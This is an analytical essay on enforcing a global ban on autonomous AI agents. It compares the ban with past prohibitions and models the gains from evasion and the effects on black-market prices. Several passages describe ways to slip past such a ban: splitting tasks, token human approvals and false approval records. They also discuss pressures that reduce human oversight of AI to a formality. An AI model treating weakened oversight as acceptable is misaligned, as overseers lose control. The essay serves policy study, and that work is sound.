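# Enforcing a global ban on a highly profitable technology: what past prohibitions show about banning autonomous AI agents

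## What would a ban on autonomous AI agents forbid, and which past bans resemble it?

A proposed ban on autonomous AI agents would forbid AI systems that pursue broad goals over long periods and choose their own steps with little human direction. It would allow AI services, which each perform a bounded task on request. Supporters hope for a "services world", where AI services do most of the useful work and nobody runs a general agent. No such ban is in force. If a legislature or a treaty created one, it would have to restrain people, firms and states that could gain a great deal by breaking it.

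Governments have banned many profitable goods and trades, including alcohol, heroin, the slave trade, commercial whaling, chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the export of strong encryption software and the sale of advanced computer chips to rival countries. Some of these bans mostly held, some were widely evaded, and legislators abandoned others. This record is useful for judging a ban on AI agents, provided we know how agents resemble the things banned before.

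### A translator and an assistant

Machine translation is a simple example of an AI service. Someone pastes in a page of German, gets back a page of English, and the job is done. In a talk titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, the researcher Eric Drexler (2018) described a translator as a mathematical function from one string of characters to another. Translating well requires some knowledge of history, some chemistry if the book is about chemistry, and a good understanding of human motives. A system could contain more knowledge about the world than any person has and still only translate. The blogger Scott Alexander (2019) made the same point for lay readers in *Book Review*, writing that a superhuman Google Translate "would just be a translation app".

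For an agent, take OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers. It connects to WhatsApp, Slack and similar channels, keeps a lasting memory, executes code and carries out scheduled tasks, according to Foroudian, in *OpenClaw open-source AI agent platform*. A scheme for classifying agents, *ASTELD* (2026), uses OpenClaw as its case study and defines an autonomous agent by four features. A large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) acts as the controller of a program that

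- keeps a record of its state from one interaction to the next,
- makes plans of several steps towards goals that a user sets,
- calls on outside tools and services to carry them out,
- acts without a human approving each step.

That definition is looser than the one an agent ban would need, because it doesn't require the goal to be broad or the period long. If a user asks OpenClaw to move a dentist's appointment, the program plans and acts, but the task has an end, and it is hard to see why anyone would outlaw it. The user could also tell the same program, on the same computer, to run an online shop for the next five years and make as much money as it can. Only the instruction and the permissions would change. A ban that allowed the first use and forbade the second would restrict how software is used more than what kind of software is allowed, which would make an inspector's job much harder.

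### Where the services world comes from

The idea of a services world goes back to Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Drexler started from how people develop AI systems, whereas writers on AI risk had mostly pictured advanced AI as a single agent that improves itself and pursues goals in the world. Research and development consists of tasks, such as proposing designs, testing them, interpreting what a client wants and monitoring a system in use, and AI can take these over one at a time. As this automation proceeds, developers end up with a service that creates new services. The whole collection can then do whatever anyone asks of it, though no single part has general competence or ambitions of its own. Drexler called this "comprehensive AI services", using "comprehensive" in place of the "general" in "artificial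 general intelligence" (AGI).

This view still allows for many agents. Drexler called a self-driving car an agent because it plans and acts, and also a service because it does a bounded job with bounded resources. The worrying systems are a smaller class of general agents that modify themselves and pursue open-ended goals, such as a "money-maximizer" acting freely in the world. Drexler held that these agents would add little that services could not supply, and much of the economics of a ban depends on that claim.

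Drexler wrote in section 12.10 of his report that AGI will probably be built "unless actively prevented", and he gave two reasons. The first is that AI services powerful enough to do nearly anything could also help somebody build a general agent, so progress in services makes agents easier to build. The second is that many people want to achieve AGI as a dream in its own right, so a ban that removed all the profit from agents would still face people who wanted to build one.

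The other statement is that no clear line separates safe services from unsafe agents. Drexler treated AGI as a branch off the same path of development that leads to better services. The remedies in that passage are technical: a better understanding of what makes a system dangerous, and security services strong enough to make a stray agent less of a threat. If agents will come unless someone prevents them, there is also a reason to ban them by law, but such a ban has no obvious text if nobody can say where services stop.

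### Drawing the line in law

The line was no clearer seven years later, when Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, surveyed the research literature and found no standard definition of the term. Leading companies also define it differently. OpenAI describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition depends on whether the model directs its own process and tool use. Lassiter and Bent treat agency as a matter of degree along five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time. A court could work with degrees, as courts do with speed limits, but a legislature would first have to set the threshold and say how to measure it. *ASTELD* borrows a five-level scale, from a tool that needs an instruction for every action to a system that operates with no human oversight,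 and places OpenClaw as high as level four. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes "autonomy certificates" to govern agents by level.

Any line between banned and permitted systems will draw reasonable objections. A ban that is too broad would cover lawful services. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (Reason, 2026) makes this objection to a bill in the US Congress. The bill is one of several in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) that target superintelligence rather than autonomy as such. If the ban is too narrow, a vendor can avoid it by splitting a long task into short ones, having a person click "approve" occasionally, and selling the result as a service.

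The drafters would also have to choose which act to forbid, and bans differ on this. Caulkins (2025), in *Legalization, Decriminalization, and Other Alternatives to Prohibitions That Create Illegal Markets*, notes that Singapore bans making, importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it. In the US, a hospital may buy cocaine as an anaesthetic, and a patient may buy an opioid on prescription but may not resell the same pills to a friend. An agent ban could likewise forbid training a model, selling agent software, running an agent, or all three. The prescription case is probably the closest match, because there too the forbidden thing is physically identical to a permitted one. Enforcers of such a law have to monitor lawful users to detect diversion.

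### The vocabulary of prohibition

A prohibition regime is a set of laws or treaties that forbids making, selling or using a good, and the bodies that enforce it. In *Global prohibition regimes* (1990), the political scientist Ethan Nadelmann studied such regimes against piracy, slavery, drug trafficking and the killing of endangered animals. He found that they arise mainly because countries acting alone or in pairs cannot stop a crime that crosses borders, and because people come to feel that the activity is wrong. A reader's notes on the article, *Nadelman* (2008), quote its account of the usual sequence. Most societies first treat the activity as legitimate; campaigners redefine it as an evil and press all states to outlaw it; criminal laws and conventions follow; and in some cases the activity shrinks to a small scale in obscure places. The campaign against autonomous agents is still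 early in that sequence, since firms sell agents openly and campaigners are still working on bills.

A black market appears where a ban leaves willing buyers and sellers. Caulkins defines an illegal market as transactions between willing parties, at least one of whom faces legal punishment for taking part. Evasion is broader and covers every way of breaking the ban while avoiding its penalties, including smuggling, concealment, false labels and false reports. A firm that secretly ran an agent for its own use would be evading the ban without selling anything.

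Regulatory arbitrage means getting around a law by doing what it forbids in a country where that is legal, or under a label the law allows. Caulkins gives the example of surrogate pregnancy, which clinics in some countries lawfully provide to residents of countries that ban it. A company could similarly rent AI agents from a country that had not signed a treaty banning them.

The evasion gain is how much more a violator earns from the banned good than from the best lawful alternative. If a trading firm could make $10 million a year with an agent and $9 million with lawful AI services, its evasion gain is $1 million a year, and the threat of punishment only has to outweigh that amount.

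The enforcement burden is all the spending and harm that come with upholding a ban. Police, courts and prisons are the visible part. Caulkins adds the violence and corruption of illegal suppliers, the greater harm each unit of the product can do when its makers are unregulated, the loss of harmless use, and the damage to public trust when enforcement is uneven. A ban on software would also intrude on privacy, since inspectors would need to know what people run on their computers.

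### Five properties that separate one ban from another

Nadelmann concluded that commitment to the norm and money for enforcement are not enough to make a prohibition regime succeed. Success also depends on how vulnerable the activity is to enforcement, and five properties of the banned good explain much of that vulnerability.

The more a violator stands to gain, the more risk and expense the violator will bear. A lawful substitute reduces that gain, and producers who can sell the substitute have less reason to fight the ban. Whether inspectors can find a violation without a tip depends on how visible production is; a chemical plant is harder to hide than a kitchen laboratory. The number of producers matters because a government can watch a dozen factories but not the whole drug trade. Caulkins points out that drugs usually come from thousands of separate individuals and small groups, despite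 the popular image of cartels.

Older bans mostly did not have to deal with copying. If customs officers seize a tonne of cocaine, somebody must grow and refine more to replace it, but if police seize a disk holding an AI agent, anyone with another copy can replace it by duplicating theirs.

The comparison of six goods below is rough. CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons) are refrigerant and spray-can gases that damage the ozone layer. A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it work, and they fit in a file.

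| Good | Gain to a violator | Lawful substitute | Visibility of production | Number of producers | Can it be copied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | High | Poor for dependent users | Low | Thousands, mostly small | No |
| CFCs | Modest once substitutes spread | Good, after some years of development | Fairly high: chemical plants | Few | No |
| Whales | Moderate | Good for oil, partial for meat | High in port, low at sea | A few fleets | No |
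| Encryption software | Little money, much privacy | Weaker encryption | Very low | Any skilled programmer | Yes, almost free |
| Advanced chips | High | Slower chips | High at the factory, low in resale | A handful of makers, many resellers | No |
| Autonomous agents | Disputed, perhaps very high | AI services; how good is disputed | High for training a leading model, low for running an agent | Few leading developers, very many who can assemble an agent | Yes, once the weights are public |

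The last row is hard to fill in because an agent has two layers. The lower layer is a model, and training one of the strongest takes large data centres that few organisations own. The upper layer is ordinary software that gives the model memory, a planning routine and access to tools. OpenClaw's code is public and runs on private machines, so the upper layer is already about as widespread as encryption software was when governments tried to restrict it. OpenClaw's users still need a model. They can rent one from a company, which could refuse them, or download one with public weights and run it on their own hardware, where no company can refuse them.

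### Why no single precedent settles the question

Each of the older bans therefore matches part of the agent case. Training resembles the manufacture of chips or CFCs, with few producers and large sites, while assembly and use resemble encryption. The profits might resemble those of the drug trade, or they might be small if services are nearly as good as agents. Someone who reasons only from CFCs will expect the ban to hold, while someone who reasons only from encryption will expect it to fail, so the choice of example determines the conclusion.

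Specialists in illicit trade warn against drawing general lessons from one kind of ban. Christine Jojarth compared efforts against narcotics, money laundering, diamond smuggling and illegal weapons, and argues that no single institutional design can suit them all. Caulkins makes a related complaint about drugs, the source of most popular lessons about prohibition. Bans do not always fail or breed violent markets, though looking at a single field can suggest that they do. The trade in counterfeit goods, for example, is among the largest illegal markets by value but produces little violence.

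The five properties can also change. Firms developed good substitutes for CFCs, for example. Whether agents can be copied depends on whether developers publish their weights and how well they guard the ones they keep. A government could influence both before it banned anything, although weights that are already public would stay public.

The largest difference may be one the table doesn't show, which is how many violations a ban can tolerate and still work. A drug ban that halves consumption has probably prevented a good share of the harm, and whale populations can recover despite some poaching. An agent ban would also be worth something despite violations if the harm from agents grows with their number, as with fraud or lost jobs. But if one sufficiently capable agent could do catastrophic damage, a ban that stopped 99 violators in 100 might fail completely. None of the five older bans in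 the table had to stop every violator to succeed.

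## How much would someone gain by breaking the ban?

If a single violator could defeat a ban on AI agents, the number of people with a reason to try matters. Their incentive is the evasion gain, which can be much smaller than the total value of AI because the ban would still let them use AI services.

Estimates of what AI is worth are a poor guide to how tempting it would be to break the ban. Some writers think the gain from breaking it is close to zero, and others think it is large enough that people will keep switching to agents whatever the risks.

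### The case that agents add little

In section 12 of his 2019 report, titled "AGI agents offer no compelling value", Drexler argues that people value an AI system for what it does, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or caring for a patient. They care about the scope, quality and reliability of the service, and about the time, money and effort it takes to get it. Companies and armies compete to have better services, but in Drexler's view that competition doesn't in itself require a system with open-ended goals of its own.

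Drexler argued that customers would not need a general agent for a problem that no existing service could handle, because some AI services would develop new services to order. Combining all these abilities in one agent that modifies itself would make them harder to check, because engineers could no longer test each part separately or have independent systems criticise one another's work.

Part of this argument is true by definition. Drexler's services are comprehensive, so in Drexler's view anyone who thinks an agent could offer something more has either misunderstood the idea or rejected it as unworkable. But two systems that can do the same things may still differ in time, cost and human effort, which Drexler counted among the things customers care about. We can't determine by definition how services would compare with agents on those.

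### The case that agents add a lot

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent researcher Gwern sees speed as the problem. Gwern compares agents with "tool AIs", which supply information and leave people to act on it. Google Maps, for example, suggests a route but does not drive the car.

The economic half of the argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one step of a process can never save more time than that step took. Suppose a person's review takes 10% of the time a decision takes and the software takes the other 90%. If the software becomes ten times faster, the whole process becomes only about five times faster, and the person takes up more than half of the remaining time. The faster the software gets, the more a firm gains by removing the reviewer. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, where a human overseer who accounts for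 half the delay would prevent the firm from ever trading more than twice as fast as it does now.

The reviewer may also stop improving the results. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of a chess program, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the players mostly picked among moves that the program suggested. From about 2007, according to Gwern, games were increasingly decided by human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

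Gwern also thinks that a system which learns to act will become better at thinking, because it can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a question and when to look something up. There is a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools, since an agent can always choose to just give an answer, as a tool would. As Gwern says, the proof assumes that the agent has learned when not to act. It also leaves out what a firm would have to pay when the agent gets this wrong.

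Gwern accepts that regulation, or fear of rare disasters, could slow or stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there".

### What has happened since

Commercial development has mostly gone the way Gwern expected. AI companies now sell agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies the AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says companies build them because users want them and it makes business sense.

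The evidence on intelligence is more mixed. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 learned by predicting text, without acting on the world, yet it could imitate agents well enough to impress Gwern. This suggests that the kind of training that tools get can produce a good deal of ability, so lawful services could be very capable and people would gain less by breaking the ban. But it also suggests that a capable tool is easy to turn into an agent, since anyone can ask it for a plan and connect it to software that carries the plan out. Even a small gain may tempt people if it takes almost no effort to obtain.

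The spread of agents is also weaker evidence against Drexler's view than it may seem. Most companies would call a coding assistant that plans, runs programs and fixes its own errors an agent, but Drexler would call it a service if it does a job that a programmer has set and then stops.

Gwern compares agents with tools that can't act at all, while Drexler compares them with services that can act within limits. Even if Gwern is right that agents beat tools, an unrestricted agent might not beat a service that books flights, writes code and returns for the next instruction. An agent ban would leave such services legal, and most of Gwern's arguments for letting AI act would apply to them too. The remaining dispute is over how much would be lost by having people set the tasks and check the results.

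### RAND's estimate for a whole economy

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, estimates the economic value of autonomy by comparing two imaginary economies that are identical in 2025. In "Tool World", AI only makes people more productive. In "Agent World", AI systems also work in place of people and can multiply.

Output in Tool World follows a standard formula from the economics of growth:

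Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is the stock of machines and buildings, A is the level of technology and L is the number of human workers. The exponent α, which Sytsma set at 0.35, measures how much output depends on capital. Agent World has one more term:

Y = K^α × (A × (L + ωN))^(1−α)

N is the number of AI agents, and ω is the number of human workers whose output each agent can match, between 1 and 10. N grows as the economy invests in computing hardware. Starting in a year between 2026 and 2030, it can grow faster than the hardware, because falling computing prices lead firms to run more agents.

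AI also affects research, which raises A. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher 10% to 90% more productive. In Agent World, each AI researcher does the work of 1 to 20 people. In both worlds, new ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates, so an economy needs ever more researchers to keep technology advancing at the same rate.

Sytsma calls the ranges for the agents' abilities highly speculative. To deal with the uncertainty, he ran 1,000 simulations of the years 2025 to 2045, each with a different random combination of values.

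| | Average growth per year | Median growth per year | Average output in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

On average, Agent World's output in 2045 was about 3.6 times Tool World's. A minority of runs pulled this average up because their output exploded, sometimes to several orders of magnitude above Tool World's. The gain in a typical run was smaller. An economy that grows at the median rate of 4.6% for 20 years ends up about 1.65 times as large as one that grows at 2.0%. In about 2% of runs, Tool World grew faster by roughly 0.1 percentage points a year. Agents in those runs were inefficient and short of computing power.

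The gain was larger where agents did more of the research. Where agents made up less than a quarter of the research workforce, the economy grew only slightly faster than Tool World. Where they made up 90% or more, its growth rate was higher than Tool World's by 2045, by more than 30 percentage points according to the detailed results but more than 15 according to the report's introduction. Sytsma infers that a country that adopts agents only partly may capture only a fraction of the benefit.

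This inference is weaker than it looks, because the share of agents was a result of each simulation and not something Sytsma set. Runs with very high shares tended to have efficient agents and plenty of computing power, which would have raised growth anyway. They don't show how much a country would gain by moving from a few agents to many while everything else stayed the same.

Sytsma also calculated that the safety of Tool World would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times the economy's 2025 output to justify giving up agents. The lower figure is for a planner who strongly dislikes risk and therefore gives little weight to the few runs with enormous booms. Both figures are low for an economy that could end up 3.6 times larger because the gains come late and are discounted. In most runs, Agent World took 10 to 15 years to pull away, and at Sytsma's 8% discount rate, a dollar of output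 in 2045 is worth only 21 cents in 2025. If the difference in growth continues after 2045, the range rises to between 2.4 and 7.7 times 2025 output.

### Why the gap is too wide for a services world

These figures would measure the cost of an agent ban only if the ban produced something like Tool World, which is much poorer than the services world Drexler described. Sytsma set AI labour in Tool World to zero, so no AI system there replaces a worker or does research without a human partner. Drexler's services would do both. A translation service replaces translators, and Drexler's account began with the automation of research. Services lack open-ended goals of their own, but Sytsma's formulas don't depend on whether an AI worker has such goals, so a service that does a person's job belongs in N just as much as an agent does.

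The number of services one person can direct would limit N in a services world. Suppose that a tenth of all workers supervise AI services, that each supervisor directs 50 of them, and that each service does the work of one person. For every 100 workers, there would be 90 people in ordinary jobs and 500 services, so the supply of labour would be 5.9 times what people alone could provide. If capital and technology stayed the same, Sytsma's formula would give 3.2 times as much output. These numbers are invented, and reaching them would take a great deal of hardware, but they show that supervised services could supply much of what agents provide in RAND's model. If each service needed its own full-time supervisor, services would add no labour, because each would take one person away from ordinary work.

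Several other assumptions probably make Agent World look better than a real economy with agents would. Sytsma wanted an upper bound on the economic benefit, so he assumed that the agents are safe, that workers who lose their jobs move smoothly to other work, and that AI and human labour are perfect substitutes. Other choices bias the estimate downward, since the main results stop at 2045 and hold fixed several features of research that AI might change.

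### What AI does at work

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests whether AI can complete 240 real projects from freelancers on the platform Upwork, including 3D design, architecture, video, audio and data analysis. The average project took a freelancer 28.9 hours and cost $632.60, though half cost $200 or less. The AI gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with what the freelancer delivered. A project counts as automated if a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good.

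The best system completed 2.5% of projects when the test came out in October 2025. *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 16.1% in July 2026. That figure covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the evaluation, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Later that month, Scale Labs' leaderboard put Fable 5 at 15.8%, or 38 of the 240 projects. Companies have since released stronger models, so today's best systems would probably do better.

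The AI systems tested in the Remote Labor Index are closer to lawful services than to the agents a ban would forbid. Each receives a brief, works for up to 24 hours within a fixed budget, hands over the result and stops. Higher scores therefore mostly reflect improvements in the lawful alternative. Those improvements may reduce the gain from breaking the ban, even as they make AI more valuable.

The test also gives some idea of what a human check was worth in mid-2026. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, which developed the index with Scale Labs, gives Fable 5's budget as up to $150 per project. If Fable 5 had spent the full $150 on every project, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, well above the average freelancer's fee. Many projects cost less than that, but somebody also has to separate the good results from the bad. The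 Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge for this, which passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. For one bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 supplied a good-looking picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and untextured.

A firm that sent such work straight to its clients would have saved a reviewer's wages but probably lost the clients, so for jobs like these an unsupervised system was then worth less than a supervised one. Human review could quickly lose its value if success rates keep rising, as it did in chess. The Center for AI Safety also got better results when a second AI system criticised the first one's work, so some of the checking may soon not need people. Drexler expected services to check one another in this way, which would make supervised services cheaper too.

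More recent models look stronger on other tests. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI systems some of the regular work at their research organisation, Epoch AI, including graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average. This can't be compared directly with the 15.8% above, because this test gave partial credit. Hong and colleagues also observe that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores, which they attribute partly to benchmarks often using tasks that are easy to grade.

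Amdahl's law may be another reason, since people still have to review much of what AI produces and decide what to do with it. If those steps are the bottleneck, an agent that also took them over might be worth much more than a service.

OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. People and AI apparently still do a lot of paid work together, though it is unclear how much of that work clients would hand to an agent if they could.

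None of this evidence compares an agent with an equally capable service under human supervision. The Remote Labor Index compares AI with freelancers, Epoch AI's test compares its work with the standards the organisation expects of its staff, and the study with Upwork covers the demand for freelance work and the size of project budgets. A direct test would give the same model and the same budget to two groups of similar businesses. In one group, people would set each task and approve the important steps, and in the other the AI would run the business for a year. The difference in profit would approximate the gain from breaking the ban, which an enforcer needs to know.

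### A worked example for one firm

Until someone runs such a test, we can at least see which assumptions matter. Consider an invented company that sells spare parts online and could let an agent manage its prices, stock and advertising indefinitely. The lawful alternative is a service that uses the same model and proposes the same decisions, with employees who set its tasks and approve what it does. Suppose that:

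- the business would earn $12 million a year before any of the costs below;
- computing costs $1 million a year either way;
- the service needs ten supervisors at $150,000 each, or $1.5 million in total;
- waiting for approval loses 5% of earnings, or $0.6 million;
- the agent makes mistakes that supervisors would have caught, at a cost of $0.4 million;
- hiding the agent costs $0.8 million, for private hardware, false approval records and extra pay for the few employees who know.

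The agent would earn $10.6 million in profit and the service $8.9 million, a difference of $1.7 million. After the cost of hiding, the evasion gain is $0.9 million a year, about a tenth of the lawful profit. The firm would still have to weigh that gain against the risk of punishment.

The result depends heavily on the cost of supervision, so the table adds two variations. In one, a single supervisor does the work of ten and catches the same mistakes. In the other, the firm is in a business where prices move quickly, and waiting for approval loses it 40% of earnings.

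| $ million a year | Basic case | One supervisor is enough | Delay is costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit with the agent, before hiding it | 10.60 | 10.60 | 10.60 |
| Profit with the supervised service | 8.90 | 10.25 | 4.70 |
| Cost of hiding the agent | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| **Evasion gain** | **0.90** | **−0.45** | **5.10** |

With one supervisor, the firm would lose money by breaking the ban even if nobody punished it. When delay is costly, it would gain more than its entire lawful profit. The same ban could therefore be easy to enforce among sellers of spare parts but very hard among traders, as we would expect from Gwern's example.

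Hiding could also cost more than $0.8 million. The firm might have to run a public model because no company would rent it a better one for this purpose, and its agent might then be weaker than the services its lawful competitors use. But a firm that already owned suitable hardware might pay almost nothing to hide. The example also leaves out motives other than profit, such as the wish to build a general agent for its own sake, which Drexler thought was common.

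### What a country would gain

A country can gain less from breaking the ban than the firms that break it. Some of the spare-parts company's extra profit would come from customers who left its lawful competitors. If those competitors are in the same country, their losses offset that part of the profit. If they are abroad, the country does gain, and its government has less reason to look closely at how the company won those customers.

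By contrast, a laboratory that makes a discovery usually captures only part of the benefit, because others build on it. In Sytsma's model, new ideas raise productivity throughout the economy, and much of Agent World's advantage comes from that increase. A government might therefore want agents to do research even if no single firm would find it worth the risk of breaking the law.

The amounts are also far larger. If supervised services captured three quarters of the benefit that Sytsma attributed to agents, and the value of the rest shrank in proportion, the country would still be giving up between 0.3 and 0.7 times its annual output. For an economy the size of the United States, that is trillions of dollars. Sytsma also estimated that enabling agents to start multiplying one year earlier would be worth about 60% of a year's output in the median simulation, and nearly four times a year's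 output in the most favourable 5%.

Sytsma left out trade, war and the spread of technology between countries, so his figures don't include what a government might pay to stay ahead of a rival or avoid falling behind one. Drexler thought armed forces need good services and have no special need for general agents, but Gwern points to the US drone programme, which struggled to hire enough pilots to oversee its aircraft, and argues that such pressures gradually reduce human control to a formality. If a few seconds' delay could lose a battle, a defence ministry might value an agent far above a supervised service that was otherwise just as good. It might also want an agent because it suspected the other side already had one.

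## How does a ban raise prices, and why does extra enforcement often add little?

A firm that secretly runs a banned agent for its own use just has to weigh its gain against the punishment. When people sell a banned good to others, the threat of punishment also raises the price, because sellers who risk prison charge more. Some buyers then buy less or stop. Most of what economists know about this comes from the illegal drug trade in the United States, where courts have punished sellers heavily for decades and undercover drug agents have recorded prices.

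### Dealers want pay for their risks

*Risks and Prices* (1986), by Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman, is the standard account, and it treats drug dealing as a dangerous job. Dealers expect extra pay for the risk of prison, lost stock and violence from other criminals, just as miners and deep-sea divers earn more than people who do similar work in safe places. If the police make more arrests, some dealers quit, those who stay can charge more, and the price rises until it covers the added risk. Seizures also raise the price. If the police take a third of all drugs, smugglers ship 1.5 kilograms for every kilogram they expect to sell, and customers pay for the lost half kilogram.

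Caulkins and Reuter (2010), in *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices*, give this breakdown of the retail price of cocaine in 1990:

| Component | Share of the retail price |
|---|---|
| Wholesale price in Colombia | 1% |
| Smuggling into the US | 12% |
| Street sellers' time | 13% |
| Higher-level labour | about 3% |
| Seized drugs and assets | 8–11% |
| Money laundering | 2–4% |
| Packaging, processing and storage | about 2% |
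| Pay for the risk of prison | 24% |
| Pay for the risk of violence | 33% |

Pay for the risks of prison and violence made up 57% of the price, including 33% for violence alone. Several of the other costs also exist mainly because of the ban. FedEx would carry a kilogram of a legal good from Bogotá to Miami for less than $50, whereas smuggling added about $13,500 to the price of a kilogram of cocaine. Dealers dilute and pack drugs by hand because owning a packing machine is risky. The figure for violence comes from Washington in the late 1980s, when the market there was near its peak and had attracted many violent young men. It may be too high for other times and places.

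### Why seizures near the source barely move the retail price

A smuggler can spread the compensation for risk over many more grams than a street dealer can. In an invented example from Caulkins and Reuter, a smuggler wants $5 million a year to accept the risk and a street dealer wants $50,000. But the smuggler moves 500 kilograms a year and the street dealer half a kilogram, so the smuggler's risk adds $10 to the price of each gram while the street dealer's adds $100. Retail sellers therefore add most of the price, and they are also the largest group the police face, with roughly a million Americans selling cocaine at retail in a year.

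Suppose heroin costs $50,000 a kilogram at the border and $500,000 on the street, and tougher patrols push the border price up to $75,000. If dealers down the chain pass on just the extra $25,000, the street price rises by only 5%. Reuter (1988), in *Quantity Illusions and Paradoxes of Drug Interdiction*, made a similar calculation for cocaine, allowing for the cost of holding and guarding more expensive stock, and found that a 10% rise in the border price would raise the retail price by about 2%.

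The price data don't fit this calculation very well. In the 1980s the border and street prices of cocaine moved almost in proportion, as if dealers added a fixed percentage at each step. If heroin dealers did that, the tougher patrols would raise the street price by 50%. Dealers might do this because more valuable stock attracts more theft. But both cocaine prices were mostly falling at the time, and something else may have been lowering them together. Caulkins and Reuter don't settle the question. They are more confident about the effect of farm prices, because the price of coca leaves in Peru has swung widely with little or no visible effect on the price of crack in Los Angeles.

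### A formula for the price

Suppose a unit of a banned good costs c to produce and deliver. The police catch a share p of all units, and each time they confiscate the unit and impose a penalty F. If the penalty is prison, F is the amount of money that the seller would consider equally bad. A seller who sends out one unit can expect to receive P(1 − p), where P is the price, and to pay c + pF. If anyone can enter the trade, new sellers will keep arriving until the expected profit is zero:

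P(1 − p) = c + pF

P = (c + pF)/(1 − p)

If c = 100, p = 0.2 and F = 200, the price is (100 + 40)/0.8 = 175, compared with 100 if the good were legal. Sellers who send out 100 units at this price break even. They spend 10,000 on production and pay 4,000 in penalties for the 20 units that the police catch, and they sell the other 80 units for 175 each, which brings in 14,000. Of the 75 that the ban adds to the price, 25 covers the seized goods and 50 covers the penalties.

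If the penalty doubles to 400, the price rises to 225. If the chance of getting caught doubles to 0.4 instead, the price rises to 300. Extra enforcement looks very effective on these numbers, so the formula alone doesn't explain why it often adds little. A likely reason is that governments find it hard to raise the chance of getting caught.

*The Market for Illegal Goods* (Becker, Murphy and Grossman, 2006) uses the same formula but adds what sellers spend on concealment. If the police doubled their efforts and sellers did not respond, p would rise to 0.4 and the price to 300. If sellers instead spent another 20 per unit on concealment and held p to 0.25, the price would be (120 + 50)/0.75, or about 227.

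### How buyers respond

How much a higher price reduces purchases depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage fall in the quantity bought when the price rises by 1%. Suppose people would buy 100 units at the legal price of 100, and a ban raises the price to 175. If the elasticity is the same at every price, they would then buy 100 × 1.75^(−elasticity) units.

| Elasticity | Units bought under the ban | Total spending (10,000 before) | Change in spending |
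|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76 | 13,200 | +32% |
| 1.5 | 43 | 7,600 | −24% |

When the elasticity is below 1, the ban makes people buy less but spend more. Overdoses and other harms from drug use should fall. Harms that depend on money, such as theft by users who need cash and violence between dealers, may get worse.

Becker and colleagues put the typical estimate of the price elasticity of demand for illegal drugs at about 0.5, though they call the data poor. Grossman, Chaloupka and Shim, in *Illegal Drug Use And Public Policy*, reject the older claim that drug users don't respond to price. Reuter, in *On the Need for Dynamic Models of Drug Markets*, cites several estimates of 1 or more. The highest come from data on heavy users, who spend much of their income on drugs. People respond more strongly when they have time to adjust. Official records of opium sales in the Dutch East Indies between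 the world wars give an elasticity of 0.7 in the short run and about 1 in the long run.

### When a tax cuts use more than a ban

When sellers make no expected profit, their total costs equal what buyers spend. If demand is inelastic (an elasticity below 1), buyers spend more in total when enforcement raises the price, even though they consume less. Sellers' total costs, which include labour, seized stock and years in prison, therefore rise too. Becker and colleagues work out how harmful a good must be to justify this enforcement.

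With an elasticity of 0.5, the price must rise by about 2% to cut purchases by 1%, so total spending rises by about 1%. For each unit that people give up, society loses what it was worth to the user, which is roughly its price, and the trade uses up extra resources worth about the same amount. So even if catching sellers costs the government nothing, the ban is worthwhile only if each unit would have done harm worth more than twice its price. With an elasticity of 1.5, the trade uses fewer resources as it shrinks, and the harm only has to exceed two thirds of the price.

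A tax raises the price without using up resources in this way. In our example, the government could legalise the good, tax it at 74 a unit and threaten untaxed sellers with enough punishment that they would still have to charge 175. Lawful sellers could charge 174 and would drive them out of business. People would buy about as much as under the ban, but the treasury would collect 74 on each unit and the police would have few illegal sellers left to pursue. Because a tax uses up fewer resources, a government that weighed the costs and benefits might choose an even higher price, which could cut use by more than the ban would have.

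That result assumes that the government can punish tax evaders severely enough, and that people don't want much less of a good simply because it is illegal. Taxes on alcohol and cigarettes offer some support for the first assumption. Miron (2003), in *The Effect of Drug Prohibition on Drug Prices*, judges from them that a tax can double or triple a price without creating a black market. Becker and colleagues say the evidence on the second assumption is unclear.

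A tax might suit AI agents if the harm grew with their number. If a single agent could cause a catastrophe, a tax would help only if it were high enough to deter everyone from running one.

### Prices fell while punishment grew

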